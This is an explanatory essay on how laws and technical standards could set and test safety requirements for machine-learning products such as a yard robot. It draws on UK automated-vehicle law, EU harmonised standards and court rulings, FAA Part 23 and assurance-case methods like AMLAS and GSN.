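The test has one serious gap for AI. Suppose the best model anyone can build misses one person in 200. The robot's manufacturer may have taken every reasonable precaution, but the robot would still be unfit for a busy yard.

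### A numerical target

A target closes that gap by setting a limit that applies however hard the manufacturer tried, for example no more than one missed person in 10,000 demands. A standard must then define a demand and a miss, specify how to choose the trials and set the statistical confidence they must provide. If the target is the only duty, a manufacturer that meets it has no legal reason to improve safety further, for example by fitting the £500 camera.

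The British government considered requiring self-driving vehicles to meet a numerical safety target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, but decided against it. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft safety principles, explains why. Early deployments will be too small to yield statistically significant results. A fair benchmark is hard to find because risk varies between types of road and some police forces have had trouble collecting collision data. Collision counts also arrive too late to help a minister decide whether to authorise a vehicle.

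These are good reasons against a target for collisions across a country. They are weaker against a target for a single protective function, because a manufacturer can stage thousands of encounters between a robot and a dummy before it sells anything. But a prosecutor would struggle with such a target, because one accident proves almost nothing about a rate of one in 10,000, whereas under the Edwards test the same accident may show that the manufacturer ignored a cheap precaution.

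### A comparison with people

The Automated Vehicles Act uses a comparison instead. The minister must frame the safety principles so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and so that roads become safer than they would be without those vehicles. The draft principles of June 2026 set the standard at equivalence with such drivers. The Department for Transport considered a higher standard but found no definition or measure of one. It also wanted to stay in line with the UN regulation, which uses almost the same comparison, and feared that extra demands would delay vehicles that could save lives.

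The phrase is already the legal benchmark for judging whether a person drives safely, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, but people disagree about how demanding it is. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported it for self-driving vehicles and 39% opposed it. In six public workshops, participants often found it ambiguous but liked it better once they understood that it meant driving better than average.

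The draft spells out the comparison in ten principles about behaviour, such as adapting to the weather and interacting safely with vulnerable road users. The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves as a careful and competent driver would, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers. A reviewer of an assurance case would ask for evidence for this reasoning step, because a vehicle can signal properly and keep its distance in every test and still have a rare fault that no human driver has. The minister has to report on the fleet's performance every year, so evidence on this step will come mainly after authorisation.

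NCC Group makes a related objection, citing the safety researcher Philip Koopman. A vehicle could have fewer accidents than people do on average and still make catastrophic mistakes that no competent person would make. Measuring average safety also takes an enormous amount of data, which the manufacturer of a yard robot will not have. Waymo, in research that the Department for Transport cites, used data from 56.7 million miles and reported 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. The department reads this as evidence that Waymo's American vehicles do better than an average driver, but cautions that the result may not apply to other operators or to Britain.

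A comparison therefore leaves more for a standard to define than the other criteria do. Someone has to decide who the careful and competent person is, which of that person's behaviours matter and how to measure them. For automated lane-keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining that person as a driver good enough to enter the country's training programme for driving examiners. For the yard, a committee might choose a licensed forklift operator who is rested, sober and familiar with the site.

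### Requiring a target as well as practicable reduction

In the ExamAI project, Kläs and his co-authors proposed that manufacturers argue both that they have reduced risk as far as practicable and that the risk meets a numerical target. In their article for KAN, Adler and Kläs describe these as independent lines of argument. They add that AMLAS, a published method for structuring safety arguments about machine learning, doesn't define "sufficiently safe". A manufacturer could follow AMLAS and still need someone else to set the limit on acceptable risk.

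Each criterion makes up for a weakness in the other. The target keeps the one-in-200 model out of the yard even if nobody can build a better one. The practicability test requires a manufacturer to fit the cheap extra camera even after it has reached the target. As technology improves, this test requires more without any change to the law.

Meeting both criteria is harder than meeting either alone. Requiring both can also exclude a product that would improve on current practice. A strict target would exclude, for example, the imperfect camera that catches most attempts to disable a robot's safety devices. Lawmakers can reduce this danger by basing the target on a comparison with current practice. They could first estimate how often forklift operators fail to notice someone in the same kind of yard, then set a target that a robot safer than those operators could meet.

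### A clause that states a full claim

With these choices made, the legislature could replace clauses A and B with a longer one:

> Clause C:
>
> (1) The manufacturer of a mobile robot must ensure that, in a yard open to people on foot and within the robot's declared conditions, (a) the robot fails to detect a person in time to stop on no more than one in 10,000 demands, and (b) the risk of injury is as low as is reasonably practicable.
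>
> (2) The declared conditions must include rain, darkness and people who are crouching or partly hidden.
>
> (3) Before supplying the robot, the manufacturer must use an assurance case to demonstrate to the authority that the robot complies with paragraph (1).
>
> (4) The manufacturer must keep the assurance case up to date while the robot is in use, and must renew the demonstration before making any change that could invalidate it.

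A demand here is an occasion when the robot would hit a person unless it braked. The target of one in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴, is illustrative, and no law or standard sets it for such a robot. The clause doesn't mention lasers, cameras or neural networks, so a manufacturer can use any technology that meets the target.

The sub-claims are the conditions that would have to be met for paragraph (1) to hold. A standards committee can use each one to work out what to write.

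| Sub-claim | What the standard would need to specify |
|---|---|
| The declared conditions match the yards where customers use the robot | How to survey yards and describe their light, weather, ground and people |
| Within those conditions, the robot misses a person on no more than one in 10,000 demands | What counts as a demand and a miss, how to select trials and what confidence to reach |
| After detecting a person, the robot stops before reaching them | Brake tests with a full load on wet, icy and sloping ground |
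| The robot slows or stops when conditions go beyond the declared ones | Tests with fog, glare and a dirty lens |
| No further reasonably practicable precaution remains | Precautions to consider, and how to record the reasons for rejecting one |
| The evidence still applies after a change | Which changes call for new trials, and how many |

Some of these sub-claims rest on assumptions about the customer, for instance that staff clean the lens and don't use the robot on ice if its declared conditions exclude ice. The manufacturer can't guarantee either. The law therefore also needs to require the company that operates the yard to keep the robot within its declared conditions.

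### Testing the target

The sub-claim about missed people shows how much work one number can create. Suppose a robot misses people at exactly the target rate. Its chance of getting through *n* independent demands without a miss is (1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the tester needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

(1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 10⁻⁴) ≈ 29,956

The manufacturer needs about 30,000 trials without a miss. At 200 trials a day, that takes 150 working days. If the robot misses one dummy, the manufacturer needs about 47,000 trials in total to support the same conclusion. The standard should require the manufacturer to plan for this in advance, so that it can't keep testing until the figures look right.

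A robot that barely meets the target will probably fail the test. Even one that misses people at half the permitted rate has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a miss, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate still fails about a quarter of the time. A manufacturer that understands this will aim for a miss rate well below the legal limit or pay for a longer test.

The trials must also resemble the real demands in the yard. Thirty thousand video frames of one man walking past a camera amount to roughly one trial, because a model that recognises him in one frame will probably recognise him in the next. If 3% of real demands happen in rain after dark, a representative sample of 30,000 trials contains only 900 of them. Nine hundred successes show, with 95% confidence, only that the robot misses no more than about one person in 300 in those conditions. The robot could meet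 the target on average while the night shift faces a much higher risk, so a standard should set a minimum number of trials for each hazardous condition. Simulation could supply some of these trials if the manufacturer shows that the model reacts to simulated rain as it does to real rain.

After the sale, a safety performance indicator can show whether the claim still holds. Suppose each robot also has a short-range sensor that works independently of the camera and stops the robot at the last moment. Whenever this sensor stops the robot for a person the camera system failed to report, the robot records a miss. The indicator is the number of misses divided by the number of demands over four weeks.

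Forty robots with 500 demands each per week would face 80,000 demands in four weeks. If they missed people at exactly the target rate, they would miss eight on average, and would miss 14 or more by chance only about 3% of the time. A standard could therefore require the manufacturer to investigate if there are 14 or more misses, and to restrict the robots to lower speeds until it finds the cause. The count leaves out people who jump aside before the short-range sensor reacts, so a low count is weaker evidence of safety than a high count is of danger.

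### Who may set the acceptable risk

Eight misses in four weeks come to about 100 a year, all within the law. If one miss in a hundred led to an injury, the forty robots would injure one person a year. Engineers can estimate these figures, but they can't determine from their expertise whether cheaper deliveries justify that injury.

An elected legislature has the best claim to decide how safe is safe enough, but it may not be able to agree on a precise standard. Before the Automated Vehicles Act, the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland consulted on three possible standards for self-driving vehicles: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accident through their own fault, and safer than the average driver. According to the Department for Transport, everyone who responded wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but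 they disagreed beyond that. The commissions recommended that the law require the minister to publish a standard.

Parliament kept more control than that recommendation implies. It put the minimum comparison in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* itself. The minister must consult businesses, road users and road safety groups while preparing the principles, and both Houses must approve the first version before the minister can authorise any vehicle. Later versions take effect after 40 days unless either House objects, so the government can revise the standard without a new Act. These steps don't guarantee clear wording, because a minister could satisfy all of them with principles so general that the real decision is made in private at authorisation.

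Private standards bodies have the weakest claim to decide, but they may end up doing so. *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* (Berendt, Danos and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is happening in Europe. It quotes the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, who wrote that standardisation is "arguably where the real rulemaking in the AI Act will occur". Neither the European Parliament nor the member states can veto the standards that the Commission requests under the Act. Companies may choose other technical solutions, but the extra cost and legal uncertainty usually push them towards the standard. Large international firms do much of the committee work, while civil society groups and academics often have only observer status.

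Their position paper argues strongly against the current system, but it accepts that standards bring consistency and flexibility and that the same approach is well established in product safety law. One of its remedies is to give civil society and academia a stronger voice on the committees. That would probably improve the standards, because a union representative is more likely than a sensor manufacturer to mention the people who crouch behind pallets. But even a perfectly balanced committee would have no mandate from the workers who bear the risk.

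It is better for the legislature to set the criterion, for a minister or regulator to set any number used to apply it, with parliamentary approval, and for the standards body to write the test. This requires a regulator with enough expertise to choose a sensible number, but NCC Group says Britain's certification agencies have a significant cyber security skills gap.

Test methods can also change the level of risk while the target number stays the same. Suppose the committee counted every person who came into the camera's view as a demand, including people walking along the far fence. These easy cases might outnumber the dangerous ones by nine to one. If the robot detected all of them, its measured miss rate would be a tenth of its miss rate for endangered people, so a robot that missed one endangered person in 1,000 would meet the target of one in 10,000. The legislature should therefore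 define in the law what counts as a demand and which people and conditions the claim must cover. It should also have the regulator approve the confidence level, but it can let the committee decide how to make the dummies.

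## How a law gives a standard legal effect

Suppose the legislature has enacted clause C, and a standards committee has written test methods for the yard robot. Following those methods gives a manufacturer no legal benefit until a rule links the standard to the clause. Legislators mainly use four kinds of rule, which differ in how hard it is for a manufacturer to choose another method and in who decides whether a new edition of the standard has legal effect.

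| Legal link | What the statute must contain | What a developer who departs from the standard faces | When a new edition takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption of conformity | Its own requirements, and a rule that authorities presume a product meets them if it meets a cited standard | It must show in another way that the product meets the requirements | When the European Commission cites the new edition |
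| Approved code of practice | A duty, a power to approve codes, and a rule of evidence for trials | In a prosecution, it must prove that it met the duty by other means | When the regulator approves the revision with the minister's consent |
| Mandatory incorporation | A duty to follow a named standard | It breaks the law, even if its product is safe | For a fixed edition, when lawmakers change the reference; for a changing one, when the standards body publishes |
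| Accepted means of compliance | Performance requirements, and a duty to meet them by a means the regulator accepts | It must persuade the regulator to accept another means | When the regulator accepts the new edition |

### Approved codes and compulsory standards

Britain's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* gives codes of practice legal effect without making them compulsory. The Health and Safety Executive can approve a code that another body wrote, or only part of one, so it could approve suitable parts of a technical standard. It must first consult other government bodies and get the minister's consent. It then issues a notice that states which code is approved, when the approval takes effect and which legal provisions the code supports.

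Under section 17, a manufacturer commits no offence merely by ignoring the code. But if a prosecutor proves that the manufacturer failed to observe a relevant provision, the court takes the related point as proved unless the manufacturer shows that it met the legal requirement in another way. For example, a code might call for brake tests on wet concrete, and a manufacturer might test its robot only on dry concrete. If the robot's stopping distance became an issue at trial, the prosecutor could rely on the missing test, and the manufacturer would have to prove that the robot stops in time on wet concrete.

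This rule of evidence helps only the prosecution, because the 1974 Act has no matching rule that a manufacturer who followed the code has met its duty. The EU presumption instead helps a manufacturer who follows the standard, and one who departs from it only loses that help. The British approach already extends to safety cases, because sections 16 to 22 of the Act apply to the 2015 safety case regulations for offshore installations.

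A law can also order developers to follow a standard. EU chemicals law, for example, requires manufacturers to use the test methods of the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) for nickel in jewellery and similar articles. If the law names a fixed edition, legislators know exactly what they are enacting, but the edition may go out of date. US federal agencies must name a fixed edition, and must amend their rules to adopt a later one. In Britain, the 1974 Act allows ministers' regulations to refer to a document "as revised or re-issued from time to time", so a standards committee can change what the law requires without government approval.

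Neither version suits a standard for assurance cases very well. A compulsory method of arguing would be a prescriptive requirement, with the same drawbacks that Adler and Kläs see in compulsory design details. But lawmakers could reasonably incorporate the vocabulary, so that "claim" and "evidence" mean the same thing to every manufacturer and assessor.

### The EU route from request to citation

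Since 1985 the EU has legislated for many products under its "New Approach". According to the case note *The harmonized standards before the ECJ*, directives set only the essential requirements, and private standards bodies define the technical details. The main bodies are CEN and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes how a text from these bodies acquires legal effect.

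The Commission begins with a standardisation request, in which it names the legal provisions that need standards, sets target dates and states what kind of document it expects. One such request, from July 1998, concerned crushed stone for building. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) quotes it at length in *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016). CEN and CENELEC had to present a work programme within three months of approval and then report every year. Their committees could propose further products, but standards for products outside the request would not become harmonised standards. A committee therefore can't obtain a presumption of conformity for an assurance-case standard unless the Commission has requested that standard.

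The Commission issued its request for AI standards in May 2023, before the AI Act was in force. Berendt and colleagues point out that the Commission therefore did not have to follow the Act's rules on consulting member states and outside groups first.

Experts from national delegations then draft the standard. They choose verbs carefully, because "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. They also label each clause as informative or as normative, which means it is part of what a user must do to conform. If they write that a manufacturer "should" look for evidence against its own claims, a manufacturer can skip that step and still conform.

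The committee adds Annex Z, a table that shows which clauses support which provisions of the law, near the end of the standard. Independent consultants appointed by the Commission check the table. If they find it sound, the national standards bodies comment on the draft and hold a formal vote. CEN approved the standard for crushed stone in September 2002, more than four years after the request.

Approval by CEN has no legal effect. The Commission has to assess whether the standard satisfies its request, and then cite it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. The presumption starts with that citation and covers only the requirements the standard covers. A member state or the European Parliament can object that a standard falls short, but the Commission decides whether to withhold, restrict or withdraw the citation. A revised edition needs its own citation, so manufacturers may have to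 wait before an improved test method gives them any legal benefit.

The presumption changes who has to produce the evidence, but Bisconti and Galisai stress that it does not remove the duty to comply. A manufacturer that follows a cited standard can point to a shared method that others have already examined, where it would otherwise have to defend its own method in detail. An authority that doubts the product then has to explain what is wrong.

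### Why a vague law weakens Annex Z

Clause B requires only that the robot be safe, so Annex Z could contain just one row, matching "safe" to the whole standard. Suppose the standard covers detection and braking, but the committee never considered battery fires. A manufacturer whose robot burns down a warehouse could argue that it met the standard and that the law therefore presumes its robot safe. The authority could reply that the standard doesn't cover fire. The table wouldn't settle the dispute, and the consultants would have had no list of legal requirements to help them notice the gap.

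Clause C gives the committee more to work with. Annex Z for an imaginary yard-robot standard might look like this:

| Provision of clause C | Part of the standard | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| (1)(a) Missed detections | Detection trials and brake tests | Full, for robots travelling at up to 30 km/h |
| (1)(b) Risk as low as reasonably practicable | List of precautions to consider | Partial, because costs differ between products |
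| (2) Declared conditions | Categories of light, weather, ground and posture | Full |
| (3) Demonstration to the authority | Structure and contents of the assurance case | Partial, because the argument may still fail |
| (4) Upkeep | Changes that call for new trials | Full |

The partial entries are as useful as the full ones because they show the manufacturer where it still needs its own argument. Bisconti and Galisai call the mapping "a contract with the presumption of conformity" and want it to be traceable clause by clause. They warn that a vague mapping weakens the presumption and increases the risk of litigation.

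Precise wording isn't always enough. The 1998 request generally called for a single test method for each property of the stone, which is feasible for a property such as sulphur content. A committee can't specify a test method for a requirement such as "an appropriate level of robustness" until somebody decides which failures matter and how many are too many. If the law doesn't specify this, the committee must either leave that row partial or decide itself.

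### The American rules for small aircraft

The United States has a long-running example of a regulator accepting standards as a means of compliance. In 2013 Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to replace its prescriptive rules for small aircraft, known as Part 23, with performance-based ones, and to use consensus standards to clarify how particular designs could meet them. The FAA did this in *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016), which covers aeroplanes with up to 19 passenger seats and a take-off weight of up to 19,000 pounds. The key section, *Accepted means of compliance* (2016), requires an applicant to comply by a means the FAA has accepted, which may include a consensus standard.

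Performance-based wording can make a rule fit new technology, as one small change shows. The old rules required take-off and climb data at temperatures up to 30°C above standard, because heat reduces the performance of fuel-burning engines. Batteries can perform worse in the cold, so this data might not have covered the dangerous condition for an electric aeroplane. The new rule requires data at any temperature within the aircraft's operating limits, above or below standard, that could reduce its performance.

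Committees at the standards body ASTM write most of the detail, and the FAA changes some of it before accepting it. The agency's first list, *Accepted Means of Compliance; Airworthiness Standards* (2018), contained 63 means of compliance based on 30 ASTM standards. According to the pilots' association AOPA, the FAA accepted 46 of the 63 as published and combined the rest with its own changes. *Part 23 Accepted Means of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards* (2026) makes further changes. It replaces "should" with "must" throughout a guide on electrical loads, and requires the supports of an engine behind and above the cabin to withstand a forward force of 18 times gravity.

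Each acceptance applies to particular editions. ASTM last updated the current master document, *Standard Specification for Normal Category Aeroplanes Certification* (2025), in November 2025, and the FAA's acceptance takes effect on 18 November 2026. This delay of about a year is short compared with the life of most statutes, though long for AI. It gives the regulator time to find weak provisions before they take legal effect.

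An applicant who doesn't want to use the ASTM standards can propose its own means of compliance or, for most requirements, use the old prescriptive rules. Abbott Aerospace, a company that commented on the draft, argued that the standards would still become law in practice because they offered the only realistic path to certification. The FAA replied that nobody had to use them, but conceded that an accepted means would probably speed up certification. The right to propose another means may be of little use to a small company, which would have to negotiate with the FAA from scratch. Negotiated methods are also harder to scrutinize, because the FAA publishes only summaries of those that companies regard as trade secrets.

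Several commenters complained that the new rules were vague. The manufacturer Air Tractor asked the FAA to write the required levels of safety into the regulation. The FAA declined, arguing that the means of compliance were the best place to set the right level for each project. It added that the new rules were meant to provide at least the same safety as the old ones, so engineers could use the old rules as a guide to how much risk each section allows. It also published a table linking the old sections to the new.

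Lawmakers who want to copy Part 23 for AI should notice how much it still depends on the older rules. An engineer unsure what a broadly worded section requires can look up the detailed rule it replaced, which is backed by decades of flying experience. Nobody can do that for a robot that uses machine learning, so an equally broad AI law would leave the required level of safety undefined. In *Accepted Means of Compliance (MOC); Airworthiness Standards* (2025), the FAA warns that novel designs, such as unmanned aeroplanes, may fall outside the accepted standards.

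Committees that write consensus standards can make mistakes even for conventional aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, told the FAA about a case where it believed consensus standards had not adequately protected against flutter, a vibration that can tear an aircraft apart. The FAA answered that its own specialists would check the standards. It also kept detailed rules for cockpit voice and flight data recorders, because accident investigators need the same data from every aircraft.

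### What could compliance with an assurance-case standard presume?

When an aircraft part passes a strength test, the result is evidence about the part itself. But a manufacturer can perfectly follow a standard for writing assurance cases and still reach a false conclusion, as Bert did with the robot he tested only in summer. If the law attached a presumption of safety to such a standard, the authority would have to presume that Bert's robot was safe because his flawed assurance case followed the required format.

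The legislature could limit the presumption to the duty to document. The authority would then presume that a manufacturer that followed the standard had a complete assurance case, but it could still reject every step of the argument. The existing ISO/IEC/IEEE standard, which deals with structure rather than quality, could support this presumption. The benefit would be modest, but Bisconti and Galisai argue that assessors need a common template and vocabulary to understand and challenge the logic. The statute would need a separate duty to keep an assurance case, because otherwise Annex Z would have no provision to map the structure to.

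A more ambitious law could extend the presumption to the duty to demonstrate safety. The standard would then need rules about the quality of the reasoning, such as requiring the manufacturer to search for contrary evidence, justify each assumption and submit the case to an independent reviewer. Following these rules makes a bad argument less likely, but a manufacturer has demonstrated safety only if the argument succeeds. No general rule about arguments can guarantee that, because even a reviewer who searches conscientiously for contrary evidence may not think of a relevant condition, such as sleet.

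The American aviation rules suggest a better way to handle this duty. When the FAA accepts a means of compliance, it accepts a method, and the agency or its authorised representatives must still find that each new design complies. An AI regulator could likewise accept a standard as a suitable method of demonstration and then judge each assurance case individually. The manufacturer would know in advance that its method was acceptable, and the regulator could still find the resulting case unconvincing.

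Section 17 of the British Act also suits a standard on reasoning, because it counts a departure from the code against the manufacturer without treating compliance as success. A manufacturer that never looked for contrary evidence has probably not demonstrated much, but one that did look may still be wrong. The section would help only if the statute contained a duty to demonstrate, since a missing step in an argument doesn't prove that the robot itself was dangerous. It would also apply only at a trial, perhaps after someone had been hurt.

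The legislature could give a standard the strongest legal effect by attaching the presumption to the safety duty itself. A standard could justify this if it set the acceptance criteria and the evidence as well as the form of the argument. For the yard robot, it would specify the declared conditions, the 30,000 detection trials, the brake tests and the precautions to install. The committee would in effect write the main safety argument once for every robot of that type. Each manufacturer would then have to show that its robot passed the tests and matched the committee's assumptions.

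With such a standard, engineers can calculate how often parts of the presumption would be wrong, which they cannot do for a standard that covers only the form of the argument. A robot exactly at the legal limit has a 5% chance of passing the 30,000 trials, and one that misses people twice as often has a chance of about one in 400. The calculation assumes that the trials resemble the real yard, so the authority should be able to rebut the presumption with data from operation.

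A general AI standard can't set thresholds that suit every product. Bisconti and Galisai note that a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose that general standards define methods and evidence, and that separate profiles set the thresholds for each sector. But a profile detailed enough to support a presumption of safety will also favour the designs its drafters had in mind. Adler and Kläs's objection to detailed requirements therefore still applies, though less strongly, because the maker of an unusual robot could show that it is safe in another way.

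The most defensible arrangement would therefore be for the law to presume only that a manufacturer following a general assurance-case standard had met its duty to document. Authorities would still judge whether the manufacturer had demonstrated safety. The law would presume safety itself only where the manufacturer met a sector standard that required testing against limits set by public authorities. Until such a sector standard existed, manufacturers would have less certainty than the words "presumption of conformity" might lead them to expect.

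### Limits set by the courts

A dispute over a cracked building brought the crushed stone standard before the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU). James Elliott Construction put up the building in Ireland in 2005 using stone from Irish Asphalt under the floors, and the repairs cost €1.6 million, according to EU Law Radar's *Case C-613/14, James Elliott Construction*. The contract required stone conforming to an Irish standard that implemented the European one (RENFORCE Blog, 2017). Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the CJEU could interpret a text that a private body had written. The CJEU held that it could, because a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal forms part of EU law.

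*The EP's 'European Standards' Resolution in the wake of James Elliott Construction* (van Cleynenbreugel and Demoulin, 2017) reports that lawyers had until recently regarded standards as self-evidently voluntary and non-binding. It also reports that the European Parliament responded in July 2017 by calling for more control and accountability. How far the *James Elliott* ruling goes remains disputed. The *Legal Opinion on the European System of Harmonised Standards* (2024) argues that the ruling's phrase about EU law concerns only the Court's power to answer questions from national courts.

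In the same judgment, the Court held that the presumption of fitness in the construction directive did not bind a national court deciding whether the stone was good enough under contract law. A robot manufacturer with a presumption under clause C could therefore still lose if a customer sued for breach of contract.

The Court went further in March 2024, in Public.Resource.Org (C-588/21 P). Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, and the Commission had withheld them to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Court annulled the refusal. It repeated that harmonised standards form part of EU law and found an overriding public interest in disclosing the four standards, because people need to know the rules to check whether others obey them. This makes it hard to read the earlier ruling as limited to jurisdiction.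 However, the Court ruled only on access to documents that the Commission holds, and it did not decide whether copyright protects standards.

Access to the standards used in assurance cases matters to people other than manufacturers. If a cited standard defined which yard conditions a robot must handle, the lorry drivers' union could read it and object to any omissions. American regulators apply a looser test of access. The FAA considered it sufficient that interested companies could easily afford the ASTM standards. ASTM International charges $80 for the master document, which is a small sum for an aircraft manufacturer but may deter a curious passenger.

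Courts also limit how much power public authorities can hand to private bodies. In Meroni (1958), the European Court allowed authorities to delegate clearly defined executive powers but not wide discretion. Lawyers disagree about whether this limit applies to voluntary standards. Medzmariashvili, in *Opening the ECJ's Door to Harmonised European Standards*, discusses the legality of the delegation in connection with the James Elliott case. In that case the Court described the standard as an implementing measure, strictly governed by the directive's essential requirements and initiated, managed and monitored by the Commission. Berendt and colleagues cite the legal scholar Martin Ebers, who objects that the Court does not check whether harmonised standards are valid.

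In Carter v. Carter Coal (1936), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set binding terms for the rest. The Court confirmed in FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025) that an agency may still use a private body's work if the agency keeps the final decision. The FAA's practice of checking and amending ASTM's standards fits that condition well. A law that made each new edition of a private standard binding as soon as it was published would be much harder to defend.

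These limits give legislators another reason to write precise claims. If the law requires only that robots be "safe" and leaves the committee to choose how many people they may miss, it is hard to argue that the law strictly governs the result.

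## What a standard for assurance cases can fix

The committee that writes an assurance-case standard has to decide what to fix, whatever legal effect a statute gives the standard. It could fix the form of the case, meaning its parts and how authors label and connect them. It could fix an argument pattern, which is a reusable piece of reasoning that links a type of claim to the sub-claims beneath it. It could fix the evidence, for example the number of trials and the conditions they must cover. Or it could fix the assessment, meaning who reviews the case, what steps they follow and on what grounds they reject it.

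Each choice would have a different effect on Bert, whose summer tests didn't reveal that his robot misses people in heavy rain.

| What the standard fixes | A rule it might contain | Effect on Bert |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Every claim needs an argument and evidence beneath it | None, because his document has all its parts |
| Argument pattern | A claim about missed people needs a sub-claim that the trials cover all declared conditions | He has to make a claim that is false, or notice the gap |
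| Evidence | A minimum number of trials must take place in rain | He has to test in rain, and finds the fault |
| Assessment | An independent reviewer must look for conditions that the tests left out | The reviewer rejects the case, if rain comes to mind |

The evidence rule is the most certain to expose the fault, but only because the committee anticipated rain. A good reviewer might also think of something the committee overlooked, such as low winter sun.

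### Form

ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 specifies the parts of an assurance case and how they connect, and the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) standard adds a way to draw them. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes GSN as the most widely used graphical notation. Claims go in rectangles, reasoning steps in parallelograms and evidence in circles, and arrows show what supports what. A hollow diamond marks a claim that the author has not yet supported.

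Drawing conventions matter because assurance cases can be very long. The safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Yu and colleagues explain that reviewers have to extract the argument from such documents before they can judge it, and may end up commenting mainly on the presentation.

Rules on form can also catch some real mistakes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published framework for arguing that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, because the framework places evidence directly beneath a claim without explaining why the evidence supports it. An inspector could notice the missing explanation without knowing anything about hacking.

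A shared vocabulary would also help. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that two teams may mean different things by a "robustness claim". They propose names for three types of claim, five types of argument and seven families of evidence. The categories overlap on purpose, so a standard could adopt them as labels but could not require every claim to fit neatly into one.

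For autonomous machinery, the closest document is VDE-AR-E 2842-61, a German application rule on developing autonomous systems. Adler and Klaes report that assurance cases are one of its key concepts. The rule calls them trustworthiness assurance cases because they cover other properties besides safety. A manufacturer could use one to answer clause C, but would have to keep the safety claims separate enough for an authority to judge them on their own. Otherwise, a strong section on privacy, for example, might make a weak section on braking look better than it is.

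### Argument patterns

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York, supplies argument patterns. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses AMLAS within a larger case, for a model trained for one purpose, such as detecting pedestrians. The patterns mainly justify the training and test data, the model's safety requirements and the metrics that show whether the model meets them. A companion method, SACE, covers the whole system, including backup components, monitoring and human oversight. The yard robot's manufacturer would therefore use AMLAS for the camera's model and SACE for the whole robot, including its brakes. A standard that adopted only AMLAS would leave out half of what clause C requires.

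Lee and colleagues distinguish templates, which are blueprints for complete safety cases, from patterns, which are smaller pieces of reasoning that a developer can combine. They offer patterns for four situations common with AI: developers discover a model's abilities only by testing it, no correct answer exists to test against, the model keeps changing, or the decision depends on a risk threshold.

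When there is no correct answer to test against, developers often argue that the new system is no worse than whatever people use now. A simple pattern for that argument might look like this, with the right-hand column completed for a robot that replaces forklift trucks:

| Part of the argument | What the pattern fixes | What the manufacturer fills in |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | [System] is no more dangerous than [baseline] in [context] | The robot, forklift trucks with licensed drivers, and a yard open to people on foot |
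| Reasoning | The claim holds if the comparison is fair and the system's measured risk is no higher | Why the robot and the drivers faced equally difficult encounters |
| Assumption | The baseline is itself acceptable | Who accepted the drivers' record, and on what grounds |
| Evidence | Results for both, on the same measure | Near misses per 10,000 encounters |
| Upkeep | A new comparison after any change that matters | Which updates to the model count |

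The fixed parts make it harder to leave out an awkward question. Lee and colleagues note that the human or automated systems used as baselines often never had any formal certification. Without a pattern, a manufacturer might assume that the forklift drivers were safe enough, but this pattern requires a reason. It doesn't test whether the reason is good, so a manufacturer who chose an unusually careless group of drivers as the baseline could still complete it.

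A pattern is also useful only when its reasoning suits the product. If no forklifts or other vehicles had ever crossed the yard, the manufacturer would have no baseline and would need another argument. A standard should therefore offer several patterns and state when each applies.

Researchers had not settled on one set of patterns when Adler and Klaes wrote in 2022. Their structure, which requires both practicable risk reduction and a numerical target, differs from AMLAS. A research project was examining how far the structure could count as a version of AMLAS, and whether its top-level claims could serve as general criteria for assessors.

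### Evidence

The main international document on evidence about AI in road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It covers AI, mainly machine learning, in safety-related systems of mass-produced vehicles other than mopeds. It deals with dangerous behaviour caused by inadequate outputs from an AI system or by developers' systematic errors. According to its summary, it describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to build a convincing claim that there is no unreasonable risk (ISO's term for its acceptance criterion).

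In the ISO draft of August 2024, the chapters on data and on the design of AI systems set objectives and general requirements. They also list work products, which are documents or results that the developer must produce and can use as evidence in the assurance case. But "unreasonable risk" has no numerical limit, so a developer can finish every work product and still need someone to decide how many errors are acceptable.

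ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI that engineers use to develop safety functions. According to BSI, the British standards body, it includes an example classification of AI, risk factors, testing techniques and measures to control failures. Adler and Klaes called the draft rule-based, contrasting this kind of catalogue with an assurance case. A catalogue helps an engineer choose measures, but the engineer still needs an argument to show that they are enough for a particular robot.

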